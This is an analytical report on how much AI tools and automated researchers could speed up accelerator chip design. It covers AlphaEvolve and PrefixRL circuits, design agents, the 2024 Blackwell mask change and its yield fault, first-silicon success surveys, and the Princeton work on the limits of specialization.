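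### Adders and multipliers

AI's results with small circuits have been less controversial, because engineers can check such circuits completely. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, the Gemini language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the logic description of a matrix-multiplication circuit, removing unnecessary bits from a design that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google planned to use the new version in an upcoming TPU.

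Google hasn't shown the circuit, so this example of unnecessary bits is hypothetical. Suppose a circuit adds up 256 products, each of two 4-bit whole numbers. Each product is at most 15 × 15 = 225, so the sum is at most 57,600, which fits in 16 bits. If the adder has 20 bits, the top four are always zero, and a designer can remove them without changing any result.

Google required verification that the new circuit still gave the right answers. For two 4-bit inputs, software can try all 256 combinations. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion a second, so engineers usually prove mathematically that the old and new circuits always give the same output. This kind of task suits an AI system well because the old circuit defines exactly what the new one must do, and a wrong proposal wastes only some computer time.

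Google has not published how much area or power the change saved. The finished chip may save less than the code change suggests, because the software that turns logic descriptions into gates removes many useless bits anyway. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. It quotes chief scientist Jeff Dean on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon, but gives no figures. Google says one of AlphaEvolve's software improvements, which needs no new chips, recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

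NVIDIA's PrefixRL designs adders and similar circuits. Adding is slow because of carries. In 999 + 1, the leftmost digit must wait for the carry to pass through the other two. A 64-bit adder that works from right to left needs 64 steps. It can be much faster if it works out, for many groups of bits at once, whether each group would create a carry or pass one on. Combining groups of 1 bit into groups of 2, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 takes only six levels, but more gates. A huge number of designs lie between these extremes, and PrefixRL searches them using reinforcement learning, rewarding reductions in area and delay.

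ALLPCB, an electronics site, reports that one of PrefixRL's 64-bit adders is 25% smaller than a comparable one from leading design software, and that Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Even if each circuit had 10,000 transistors, they would make up less than 0.2% of the H100's 80 billion. Making them all a quarter smaller would free less than 0.1% of the chip. The circuits could still make the chip faster if some are on its slowest signal paths.

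NVIDIA also developed NVCell, which uses reinforcement learning to lay out standard cells, and trained a language model, ChipNeMo, on its own design material to answer engineers' questions and write scripts.

### Agents that carry out whole designs

Each of the tools above does one job, but an agent built on a language model can move between jobs by running the same software that engineers use. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes general-purpose coding agents that design analog circuits, which handle continuous signals instead of ones and zeros, in an open 130-nanometre process. The agent writes a program that generates the circuit and its layout. It then runs a simulator, checks that the layout obeys the factory's rules and matches the circuit, and calculates the unwanted electrical effects of the wires. It reads the results as text and images, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong,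 corrects the program and tries again. Agents can do this with little special preparation because they write the test scripts themselves.

Such agents make chip design accessible to beginners. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), 18 high-school students without experience used a chat agent to design chips that produce a video signal. After 90 minutes, all eight groups had a working design for a 130-nanometre process. The students worked with Tiny Tapeout, a project that has helped people complete more than 2,000 small designs in three years. Such designs are ready to send to a factory when they pass the automatic checks, though a chip can still have faults that appear only once it is made.

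Earlier systems mostly stopped at the logic description. *NL2GDS* (2026) aims to turn a plain-language description into a finished layout using open-source tools. It credits the 2023 project Chip-Chat with showing that an engineer can design hardware in conversation with a language model. That project designed a small 8-bit processor and sent it for manufacture, but the engineer had to guide the model throughout. According to *NL2GDS*, the difficulties Chip-Chat identified included keeping track of a long design conversation.

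Agents seem to do better when they don't write the logic directly. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents write ordinary program code, which a compiler turned into a logic description, and then improve that description. Across 11 tasks, the resulting designs ran 2.6 times as fast on average as those that agents had written directly as logic. Ding and colleagues say this is because the compiler already contains much of the knowledge a hardware designer needs, and the final step recovers some of the speed the compiler misses. They tested the designs on FPGAs, so they didn't have to manufacture any chips. The 2.6x compares two ways of using agents, so it doesn't measure how far the agents are from an expert engineer.

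Companies have also used agents and other AI tools in their own accelerator projects, but they rarely publish success rates or how much human help the tools needed. Benchmarks don't fill this gap. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of autonomous chip design, cites benchmarks such as RTLLM, which tests whether a language model can write a logic description. Even a perfect score on such tasks wouldn't show whether the model could design a GPU's memory system.

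### Does chip design suit automated researchers?

The best argument for automating chip design is that computers can score most of the work. AlphaEvolve, PrefixRL and the analog agents all rely on quick, repeatable tests that don't require waiting for a factory. The same approach can speed up some calculations in process research. Google DeepMind says that Substrate, a company that works on semiconductor manufacturing, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times as fast. But process engineers still have to confirm their results on wafers.

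The quick tests aren't always reliable. A small arithmetic circuit takes seconds to evaluate, but a whole accelerator running a language model is too large to simulate in full detail for every idea. Designers therefore use simplified models, and the more they simplify, the more an automated researcher risks repeating AlphaChip's mistake on BlackParrot. Google's software model of the first TPU had an average error of about 8%, so it could easily miss a 3% gain unless the errors were nearly the same for the old and new versions. Number formats need a different test, because only a long training run can show whether a network still learns with them.

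Incomplete specifications are a different problem. AlphaEvolve had a complete specification, the existing circuit. A new memory system starts with a document that people wrote, which may not specify, for example, what should happen when two processing blocks write to the same address at the same moment. Two teams of agents could make different but reasonable assumptions and pass all their own tests, and the finished chip would still give wrong answers. More simulation doesn't help unless someone notices the gap and tests that case.

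Training data are also scarce. Programmers have published a lot of software, but companies keep the designs of their best chips secret. Google trained AlphaChip on only 20 blocks, and it released the trained network but not the blocks. When Cheng and colleagues tried to pre-train AlphaChip on variants of MemPool Group, training worked with three or four variants but failed with five or seven. The failures may reflect a weakness of this method, since larger and more varied training sets usually help neural networks. Companies such as NVIDIA and Google can train models on their own past designs, so the shortage is worse for startups and universities than for the companies that design most accelerators.

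Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. According to the summary published with his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, he expects AI agents to take over entry-level coding jobs but not hardware design. His account of a bioinformatics chip he once built with a student gives this view some support. He said that anyone could write the logic for the chip's central calculation "in an afternoon", and that the hard part was everything around it. AI's published successes are mostly in the kind of work Dally considers easy, such as arithmetic circuits and small self-contained chips.

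Still, the size of the job is not a good reason to dismiss automation, because a large job offers more work to automate. Much of that work is writing tests, finding bugs and adjusting layouts, which agents already do on smaller designs. NVIDIA seems less doubtful than its chief scientist, since its venture arm has invested in Ricursive Intelligence, the startup Goldie and Mirhoseini founded to automate chip design.

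Saving labour also doesn't save a proportional amount of time, because manufacturing still takes as long. Suppose a new accelerator takes two years to design and one year to manufacture and bring up. If automated researchers did the design work ten times as fast, the project would take 1.2 years instead of 3, a 2.5x speedup. Even instantaneous design would raise this only to 3x.

### Faster design and better architectures

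Most of these tools don't change the architecture. AlphaChip arranges a chip's blocks without changing what they do, and PrefixRL designs adders that give the same sums as any other adder. Such tools can help designers release the same chip sooner or make it slightly smaller, but they don't produce new ways to multiply matrices.

Faster design can still make chips better if engineers know of improvements they don't have time to include. Google's first TPU is the clearest example, because its team might have added faster memory if it had had more time. Automated researchers could have helped even if they had no new ideas.

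Faster design would also make more specialized chips worth designing. In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares para que la IA* (2026), Goldie argues that a company has to be very selective when a chip takes six months to two years to design, but could make custom chips for many applications if it took a week. Li (2026), in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, makes a similar case for chips suited to particular AI models and uses. Goldie and Li both have companies to promote. Goldie's company, Ricursive, had no commercial chip in January 2026, and its case rested on its founders' earlier work rather than on public benchmarks, according to CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. Even a chip designed in a week would take months to manufacture.

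Some systems attempt the harder task of searching for a better architecture. *Beacon* (2026) uses several language-model agents to choose the hardware parameters of AI accelerators that combine different small dies in one package. Twelve parameters with ten options each would give a trillion designs, and simulating them all at one minute each would take nearly two million years. Agents can help by reading results and documents and deciding which few designs are worth simulating. NVIDIA's MAGNet did a similar search with a conventional optimiser.

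These searches can only find designs within the options that people give them. An optimiser that chose cache sizes and core counts for a 2016 GPU could have improved it, but it would not have invented the tensor core, because no setting of those parameters multiplies a matrix with one instruction. Agents that write code have more freedom. AlphaEvolve's counterintuitive circuit suggests that AI can find designs engineers overlook. So does AlphaChip's doughnut-shaped arrangement of components, which, according to Infobae, surprised engineers before it proved better. In both cases, though, people had defined the task. None of these systems has publicly produced an architecture or number format that matters as much as the tensor core.

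A forecast depends on whether automated researchers only speed up chip design or also find new architectures and number formats. Suppose design has three doublings left and engineers achieve one every two years. If automated researchers only work twice as fast, the three doublings take three years instead of six, and then the gains from design end. A fourth doubling would require new architectures or formats.

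## The Blackwell redesign of 2024 and the tests that need real silicon

A factory still has to make a chip in quantity, however fast automated researchers design it. In the summer of 2024, NVIDIA had working samples of its Blackwell GPU, but too many of the chips failed in production, and the company had to change the masks just before mass production. The change took weeks, and getting the corrected chips through the factory and into servers took months.

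### The fault and the mask change

In May 2024, Huang told investors that Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter of NVIDIA's financial year, which ended in late July, according to Quartz. NVIDIA did ship samples to customers that quarter. In early August, the news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay the chips, according to *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024). NVIDIA replied that production was on track to increase later in the year, and TSMC did not respond.

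According to *Why the Blackwell delay?*, a forum post that reproduces part of The Information's report, TSMC's engineers found the flaw in the weeks before the report, while preparing for mass production. It involved the piece of silicon that connects Blackwell's two dies. NVIDIA had to adjust the design and do another test run at the factory, while machines that TSMC had reserved for Blackwell stood idle. These details come from unnamed people.

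NVIDIA confirmed the main point on 28 August in its *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US financial regulator that reports "a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield". Yield is the share of manufactured chips good enough to sell. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* quotes Huang as saying that the mask change was complete and that the chip had needed no functional changes. The company wrote off $908 million that quarter, about 3% of its revenue, mostly for failed Blackwell parts.

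Huang later said of Blackwell, "It was functional, but the design flaw caused the yield to be low," and called the flaw entirely NVIDIA's fault, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. He dismissed stories of a quarrel with TSMC as fake news. He also pointed out that a Blackwell computer needs seven kinds of chips, all of which NVIDIA had designed from scratch and had to bring into production at the same time.

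The length of the delay depends on what one measures:

| What slipped | Earlier plan | Later date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass production at TSMC | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | The Information |
| Large shipments | Fourth quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 | The Information |
| Servers with 72 GPUs | Early November 2024 | January 2025, then early December 2024 | Culpium |

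The last row comes from Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, which puts the final delay at only about a month. NVIDIA never announced a delay. It had promised shipments in the second half of the year, and Fortune (2024) noted that the new date fell near the end of that period. Sales then grew quickly. NVIDIA had forecast several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025, and it took in $11 billion, according to CRN's article on the company's results, *Jensen Huang*.

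### Why simulation missed it

NVIDIA's statements don't explain what lowered the yield. In the most detailed account, *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, the analysts Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) trace the low yield to the package that holds the two dies and their memory. Earlier packages of this type set all the dies on one slab of silicon. Silicon is brittle, and by 2024 the slabs had reached about the largest size TSMC could handle. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use a newer package, CoWoS-L, which replaces the slab with an organic layer containing small silicon bridges. The bridges carry 10 trillion bytes a second between the two dies, so TSMC has to place them very accurately.

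The materials expand by different amounts when heated. Silicon grows by roughly 3 millionths of its length per degree, and organic packaging materials can grow five times as much. If a package 50 millimetres wide cools by 200 degrees after soldering, silicon shrinks by 0.03 millimetres and such an organic layer by 0.15. The difference is larger than the spacing of the finest contacts, and it can bend the package. Patel and colleagues report rumours that NVIDIA had to redesign the bridges, the GPU's top few layers of wiring, and the contacts between the bridges and the GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* notes that nobody had officially confirmed this explanation. The explanation does fit what Huang said, since new wiring and contacts would alter the masks but not what the chip computes.

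A logic simulator could not have found such a fault because, according to Huang, Blackwell's logic was correct. Engineers can also simulate heat and mechanical stress, but those simulations need accurate data on the materials and on how precisely the factory places each part. For CoWoS-L, nobody had data from large-scale production.

Working samples do not rule out a yield problem either. Suppose engineers expect 90% of packages to work, but only 80% do. In a batch of 20, they would expect 18 good ones and get about 16. Even with a true yield of 90%, about one batch in eight would have 16 or fewer, so they might blame bad luck. In a batch of 1,000, the gap between 900 and 800 would be too large to blame on chance, but a company makes that many only when it is close to mass production.

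NVIDIA might still have caught the flaw earlier. The Information reported that finding a serious design flaw so late is highly unusual, because chip designers normally do several test runs first. If Huang was right to call it a design flaw, more careful modelling of the package might have exposed it. Automated researchers could run many more such models than NVIDIA's engineers did, but they would still need measurements from real packages to know which models to trust.

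### How often first silicon fails

Blackwell was unusual in how late the fault appeared, but most chips need a second version. Every two years, Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, surveys engineers together with the Wilson Research Group. Among other things, they ask whether the first manufactured version of a chip was good enough to go into production. Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, gives the results up to 2024, and Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds the latest one:

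| Survey year | Success with first silicon |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The fall since 2024 is probably too large to be chance. The 2026 survey had 604 participants, but some of them work on FPGAs and don't belong in this table. If about 300 people had answered the question in each of the last two surveys, chance would explain a difference of about 5 percentage points at most, but the actual difference is 9.

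Some of the decline may come from a different mix of projects and a broader idea of what counts as a fault, rather than from engineers getting worse at their jobs. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that more respondents now work on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are harder to get right than simple chips. Respondents also report more respins related to firmware (the software built into a chip), safety and security. Siemens sells tools meant to solve the problem, so it has a reason to stress the worst figures. Even so, a company that plans a new accelerator should expect at least one respin.

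Verification takes up roughly half of project time, and most projects are behind schedule, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. That makes verification the largest target for automation. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using AI beyond trials, but only 9% describe it as broadly integrated. They use it mainly to find the causes of bugs, write tests and identify which parts of a design the tests have missed. First-silicon success fell while these tools spread, so they have not yet made up for the growing difficulty of the chips, though the fall might have been steeper without them.

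### What a respin costs

The masks are a small part of the cost. Liu and colleagues estimate that each mask for a 5-nanometre process costs $430,000, so ten new masks would cost $4.3 million, less than half a percent of NVIDIA's write-off. Designing the chip costs far more. Dally estimates that a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, which would cost $900 million if each person-year cost $300,000. NVIDIA spent $3.1 billion on research and development in the quarter of the mask change.

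Lost time can cost more than either. With Blackwell sales at $11 billion a quarter, each month of delay would have postponed nearly $4 billion of revenue. NVIDIA made up for some of this by selling more of its older Hopper GPUs, which a startup with a single product could not have done.

*Defying Moore* says a chip on an advanced process typically takes about 18 months to go from the logic description to bring-up. Google was somewhat faster with its first TPU, which took 15 months even with architecture and deployment included.

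Much of the time after tape-out goes into making the wafers. By a common rule of thumb, a factory needs one to one and a half days for each mask layer, so a process with 70 layers takes 10 to 15 weeks, not including packaging and testing. More engineering talent at the design company would not speed up the etching and deposition steps.

A corrected chip can take less time to make than the first version. The factory builds a chip from the bottom up, transistors first and wiring last. If it has set aside wafers with finished transistors, and the correction affects only the top ten layers, it can turn those wafers into corrected chips in about two weeks. If the fault is in the transistor layers, it has to start again with blank wafers. NVIDIA hasn't said which it did. If the rumours about the top wiring layers are right, the quicker method was possible, which would help explain why the servers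 were only about a month late.

### Software after the chip works

A new GPU usually runs far below its best speed when it reaches customers. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Dally said that when the H100 came out, NVIDIA had about a week to prepare its results for one round of the MLPerf benchmark. Six months later, for the next round, better software made the same hardware run 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The first results were low because NVIDIA had so little time to prepare, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

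Much of this tuning goes into kernels, the programs that carry out a single operation on a GPU, such as a matrix product. A good kernel keeps the tensor cores busy by fetching the next block of numbers while they multiply the current one. The best order of steps depends on the sizes of the chip's memories and on its instructions, so a new architecture can make old kernels useless. According to Ibarra and colleagues, kernels written for Hopper's tensor cores do not run on Blackwell, and engineers had to rewrite them from scratch. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, but engineers still have to tune them to reach full speed. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, is a new architecture and will need another round of rewriting.

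Ibarra and colleagues also estimate how much Blackwell has improved since its launch by comparing CoreWeave's results for an early Rubin system with those for two Blackwell systems, all running DeepSeek R1. At 150 tokens a second per user, Rubin produced about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 with software from 2025, and two to four times as many as the newer GB300 with software from July 2026. Blackwell systems therefore became 2.5 to 5 times as productive per megawatt in about a year. Some of that gain came from the GB300's better hardware, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified CoreWeave's measurements.

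Kernel writing suits automated researchers for the same reasons that small circuits do, and a test on a real GPU takes only seconds. These researchers could also start before the chip exists by using a simulator or an emulator, though the final tuning needs the finished chip.

The benefit is smaller than a 2.5x to 3x speedup suggests, because human engineers eventually reach the same speed. Suppose a chip's speed rises steadily from 1 to 2.75 over its first six months, so that it averages 1.9, or 68% of the final value. If the best software were ready on the first day, the owner would gain about two extra months of work at full speed from a chip that may run for five years. Automated researchers would add more than that only if they found faster kernels than people ever do.

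### What automated researchers could speed up

A rough calculation shows how these waits combine. It starts from the 18 months in *Defying Moore* and the six months of tuning for the H100, and assumes that manufacture and bring-up take five of the 18 months. It also assumes one respin, with a month to find and correct the fault and three to make the new chips. In the second column of figures, automated researchers do all the design, debugging and programming ten times as fast. In the third, they also verify the chip so well that it needs no respin.

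| Stage | Months now | Ten times faster work | Also without the respin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 13 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| First manufacture and bring-up | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and correcting a fault | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second manufacture | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tuning the software | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 28 | 10 | 6.9 |

Doing the work ten times as fast makes the whole project 2.8 times as fast, and avoiding the respin as well raises this to 4.1 times. Better verification therefore saves both engineers' time and trips through the factory, and making fewer trips is the only way chip designers can reduce the time spent there. It would not catch every fault, since a chip with a problem like Blackwell's could pass any number of logic tests.

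Faster thinking speeds up process development much less than chip design, because process engineers wait for the factory after every wafer run, while chip designers wait only once or twice per product. If a run takes three months and the engineers need another month to analyse the results and plan the next run, doing that month's work ten times as fast shortens the cycle from 4 months to 3.1, a speedup of only 1.3x. Tests of a few steps take less time, and factories try many settings in parallel, so some experiments involve less waiting than in this example. Automated researchers might also choose better experiments and need fewer runs, but they would still have to wait for the results of one run before working out the next recipe.

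Blackwell shows that a gain credited to chip design can also depend on manufacturing. Dally attributes a doubling of performance to putting two dies in one package, and he does not count it as a process gain. Yet it depended on a packaging method that TSMC had never used at such volumes, and the fault appeared only when TSMC prepared to do so. If future design gains also come from stacking memory or joining more dies, as Ma and Patterson's proposals suggest, chip designers will have to wait for physical trials more often than they did when they added tensor cores.

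A finished design may also have to wait for factory capacity. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC could not package as many Blackwell chips as NVIDIA wanted, even apart from the flaw, and that it was building a new plant and converting an old one for CoWoS-L. NVIDIA has to order ahead, and in July 2024 its commitments for inventory and manufacturing capacity came to $27.8 billion. Designers can sometimes work around a shortage. According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA planned a single-die Blackwell that would fit the older package, and wanted to ship a new server for it within six months of starting the design. Automated researchers could produce such substitutes faster, but this one would have had only half the B200's memory bandwidth.

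## How much gain is left: the Princeton study of specialization limits

Automated researchers can speed up chip design only while there are improvements left to find. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argued in *The accelerator wall* that specialized chips owe most of their progress to better transistors and will stop improving soon after transistors do. AI chips have since beaten the study's forecast, mainly because designers switched to shorter number formats, which can't get much shorter. Published measurements suggest that design alone could make a programmable chip about four times better at running trained models.

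### Chip specialization return

The study's main measure is the chip specialization return, which shows how well designers used the transistors they had:

specialization return = total gain / gain that the transistors alone would explain.

Suppose a new chip is 12 times as fast as an old one and has four times as many transistors, each of which switches 1.5 times as fast. The transistors account for a gain of 6x, so the specialization return is the remaining 2x. This return includes every gain that doesn't come from the transistors, including gains from better algorithms and software.

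To estimate what transistors alone would explain, Fuchs and Wentzlaff built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Its inputs are the manufacturing process, the die size or transistor count, the clock speed and the power limit. If a chip's transistor count is unknown, the model estimates it as

4.99 billion × D^0.877,

where D is the die area in square millimetres divided by the square of the process name in nanometres. For an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nanometres, D is 32 and the estimate is 104 billion. The H100, a 5-nanometre chip of about that size, has 80 billion.

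The model then caps the number of transistors that can work at once, to keep the chip within its power limit. Without that limit, it estimates that an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nanometres could do about 1,000 times as much work per second as a 25-square-millimetre chip at 45 nanometres. With a limit of 800 watts, the estimate falls to about 300 times.

### Bitcoin, video, games and neural networks

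Bitcoin miners compute the SHA-256 function over and over. Between 2012 and 2016, chips built only for this task became 510 times as fast per square millimetre. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves a specialization return of 1.7x. Elsewhere the paper gives these figures as almost 600x, 300x and about 2x.

The large design gain came earlier, when miners switched from general-purpose processors to mining chips. The best mining chip did about 600,000 times as much work per square millimetre as a CPU, so even the weakest must have done about 1,000 times as much. Designers found few improvements after that. One of them, ASICBoost, gave a one-time gain of 20%.

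| Chips | Speedup so far | Specialization return | Further speedup projected | Further efficiency gain projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners | 510x | 1.7x | 2–20x | 1.4–5x |
| Video decoders | 64x | below 1 for the fastest | 3–130x | 1.2–14x |
| GPUs running games | 16x | 1.0–1.6x | 1.4–2.5x | 1.4–1.7x |
| FPGAs running neural networks | 9–24x | up to 6x | 2.1–3.4x | 2.7–3.5x |

The fastest video decoders used their transistors less effectively than the baseline chip. One from 2017 had about 36 times as many transistors, which let it process more of the picture in parallel, but its speed rose by less than expected from the extra transistors.

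For graphics, Fuchs and Wentzlaff used results from 24 games. The first GPU design on a new manufacturing process tended to have a lower specialization return than its predecessor on the old process, but the return recovered in later designs on the new process. The return hardly changed over the whole period. NVIDIA's 16-nanometre Pascal generation had about the same return as its 65-nanometre Tesla generation.

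Neural networks on FPGAs are the study's only AI case and the only case with a large return. Researchers were still finding better ways to run AlexNet and VGG-16, two image-recognition networks. One team, for example, used a mathematical transform that reduces multiplications in small image filters. But the data cover only four years, and the fastest designs got their last gains from using more of the chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured.

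In an article for SIGARCH, a computer-architecture society, they describe this as a paradox. Tasks that are stable, simple and easy to split into parallel parts gain the most from specialization, but designers also soon find a nearly optimal design for them.

### Why there are only so many ways to specialize

The study divides specialization into three methods: simplifying a circuit, splitting the work among many copies of it, and building special circuits for particular steps. The first TPU used all three, with 8-bit multipliers, a large array of them, and a separate unit for the functions between layers.

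Each method has a limit. Splitting the work stops helping once every independent operation has its own unit. To add up eight products, a chip can do all the multiplications at once, but it then needs three rounds of addition to turn eight numbers into four, then two, then one. Extra units can't reduce the total below four steps.

The most extreme form of specialized circuit is a table that stores the answer for every possible input. A table for the product of two 8-bit numbers needs 65,536 entries, but one for the sum of four such products needs 2⁶⁴, far more than any chip could hold.

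Large neural networks are far from the limit on how finely their work can be split into parallel parts, because a matrix product contains millions of independent multiplications. The chip runs out of transistors and power first. Smaller tasks can reach the limit. When Fuchs and Wentzlaff simulated an image filter, adding units stopped helping once the chip was using all the parallelism in the task.

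The filter was one of 16 tasks they simulated, along with matrix multiplication, sorting and encryption. On average, parallel units contributed most to the speedup, and better transistors most to the energy savings. Parallel units also require transistors, so both gains depend on manufacturing.

### How the study projected the limits

Fuchs and Wentzlaff plotted the performance of the best chips for each task against the physical capability of their transistors. They extended the trend to the best chip their model allowed at 5 nanometres, which they took to be the last process. For the higher projections, they assumed that performance keeps rising linearly with physical capability. For the lower ones, they assumed that it rises with the logarithm of capability, so each doubling adds a fixed amount of performance.

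The projections therefore include gains from moving to 5 nanometres as well as from better design. They also depend heavily on the assumed size and power of the chips. The 130x projection for video decoding, for instance, assumes a decoder can use 7 watts, ten times as much as the most power-hungry chip in the data.

### AI chips since 2019

The study made no forecast for AI GPUs. Its closest forecast, for FPGAs, was a gain of at most 3.4x in speed and 3.5x in energy efficiency at 5 nanometres. NVIDIA's H100 reached 7.9 times the dense 16-bit peak speed of the V100, a 2017 GPU, but used 2.3 times as much power, so its efficiency rose 3.4x, just within the forecast limit. The B200, made on a refined version of the same process, reached 5.4 times the V100's efficiency, so the forecast was too low even with the number format held fixed.

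The method fits AI chips better than the forecast does. This table divides the gains from the V100 to the B200 by the growth in transistors:

| What is compared | Total gain | Growth in transistors | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic on both | 18x | 9.9x | 1.8x |
| Shortest format on each, dense | 80x | 9.9x | 8.1x |
| Shortest format on each, with sparsity if supported | 160x | 9.9x | 16x |

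With the format fixed, the return was 1.8x in seven years, or about 9% a year, and part of that came from a higher clock speed. This is close to what the study found for mature tasks. Tensor cores had a much larger effect earlier. The V100 did about ten times as many operations per transistor as the K20X, although the comparison includes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Like the switch to Bitcoin chips, adding tensor cores was a gain that designers could make only once.

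*KHARMA* (2024), a paper on astrophysics software, reports a similar pattern over a longer period, from 2006 to 2023, when the floating-point performance of GPUs grew by about 40% a year, in step with their transistor counts.

Shorter numbers and sparsity raise the return to 8x or 16x because they change the computation. A Bitcoin chip has to calculate every bit of the hash exactly, but a neural network still works if the chip rounds its weights or skips some of them. The study counts the first TPU's 8-bit multipliers as specialization, so its method can include such changes, but it didn't predict how far they would go. Google's claim that TPUs have got past the accelerator wall also depends partly on a shorter format.

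Two of the study's physical assumptions have already proved wrong, and both errors made its projected limits too low. Manufacturers have moved beyond 5 nanometres, and power has limited chips less than the model predicted. Under the model's formula for the newest processes, a 400-watt chip could run about 24 billion transistors at 1 gigahertz, but the A100 runs 54 billion at 1.41 gigahertz, which is equivalent to 76 billion at 1 gigahertz.

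### Area bloating

Seven years later, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) returned to the question in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, which models the next eight manufacturing processes, from 3 nanometres to A1.8 (named after 1.8 ångströms). They conclude that chip area will become a major limit because transistors are no longer shrinking fast enough. To keep up the performance gains customers are used to, a chip would need at least 78.4 times the area by the end of this period and cost at least 117.4 times as much to make.

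Chips can't grow to 78.4 times their area. An 800-square-millimetre die would become nearly 63,000 square millimetres, about nine-tenths the area of a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Either buyers would have to accept slower progress, or designers would have to get more from each transistor.

Manufacturers can also stack layers of silicon, which adds area without making the chip wider but concentrates the heat. Earlier researchers warned of "dark silicon", parts of a chip that have to stay switched off to keep the chip from using too much power. Yu and Wentzlaff find that liquid cooling can keep all the silicon working if the number of layers is limited.

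Current products give some support to this. *DeepStack* (2026), a study of accelerators with 3D-stacked memory, reports that NVIDIA's Rubin already handles at least 1.34 watts per square millimetre with liquid metal and fine cooling channels. The fastest design in the paper stays below 0.8 W/mm².

Yu and Wentzlaff recommend less specialized accelerators for chips that combine many functions. One reconfigurable block could replace several single-purpose ones and save area. They also expect customers to keep chips longer, which favours designs that can run future software.

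### What each source could still give

The table lists the gains that seem realistic from each kind of design change, relative to a current GPU. They mostly apply to running models rather than training them.

| Source | Gain left | Reason | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction overhead | 1.1x | Only about 11% is left to remove | The 11% is Dally's own estimate for NVIDIA's GPUs |
| Shorter numbers, running models | 1.5–2x less weight traffic | Most models lose accuracy below 4 bits | Models trained with very short weights might allow more |
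| Shorter numbers, training | close to 1x | 3 bits would hardly beat 4 | A better rounding method could change this |
| Sparsity | 1.2–1.3x | Only some operations speed up | Developers have to release pruned models |
| On-chip data movement | about 1.7x, at most 2.1x | It takes 53% of the energy in an NVIDIA research accelerator | The share may differ in a full GPU |
| Single-model chips | 7–9x for a small model | The chip doesn't have to fetch weights | The figures come from Taalas, and models go out of date |

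For a programmable chip that runs finished models, the middle values multiply to 1.1 × 1.75 × 1.25 × 1.7 = 4.1x, or about two doublings. This figure is rough because it mixes savings in energy, traffic and time, and because the gains overlap, since shorter numbers already reduce the energy for moving data. A new idea as good as the tensor core would make the total much larger, but nobody can estimate that gain in advance.

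The 7–9x gain for single-model chips can't simply be multiplied by the other gains in the table, because it already includes savings from short weights and data movement. It's also the least secure of these gains. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that specialization is worthwhile only while the operation designers target remains a large and stable share of the useful work. The TPU met this condition because Google built it for dense matrix arithmetic in general rather than for one model.

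### Memory bandwidth caps the total

The energy savings in the table don't make a chip faster if it has to wait for off-chip memory, and neither would faster tensor cores. For example, memory bandwidth limits the B200 to about 57 tokens a second for one user with a 70-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, according to the newsletter article *We wouldn't build a GPU today*.

Amdahl's law describes the effect on a whole workload. If a share p of the running time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

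speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a chip spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for memory. If arithmetic becomes ten times as fast, the workload runs 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would only double the speed.

Bandwidth also improves, but more slowly. At the rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, 62% a year for dense 16-bit arithmetic and 23% for bandwidth, arithmetic would be 11 times as fast after five years and memory 2.8 times as fast. The workload would take 0.5/11 + 0.5/2.8 = 0.22 of its old running time, making it about 4.4 times as fast. The chip would then spend 80% of its time waiting for memory, so further gains in arithmetic would add little speed.

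Buying more bandwidth is expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8% a year, taking about nine years to double, while 16-bit operations per dollar grew by 41% a year.

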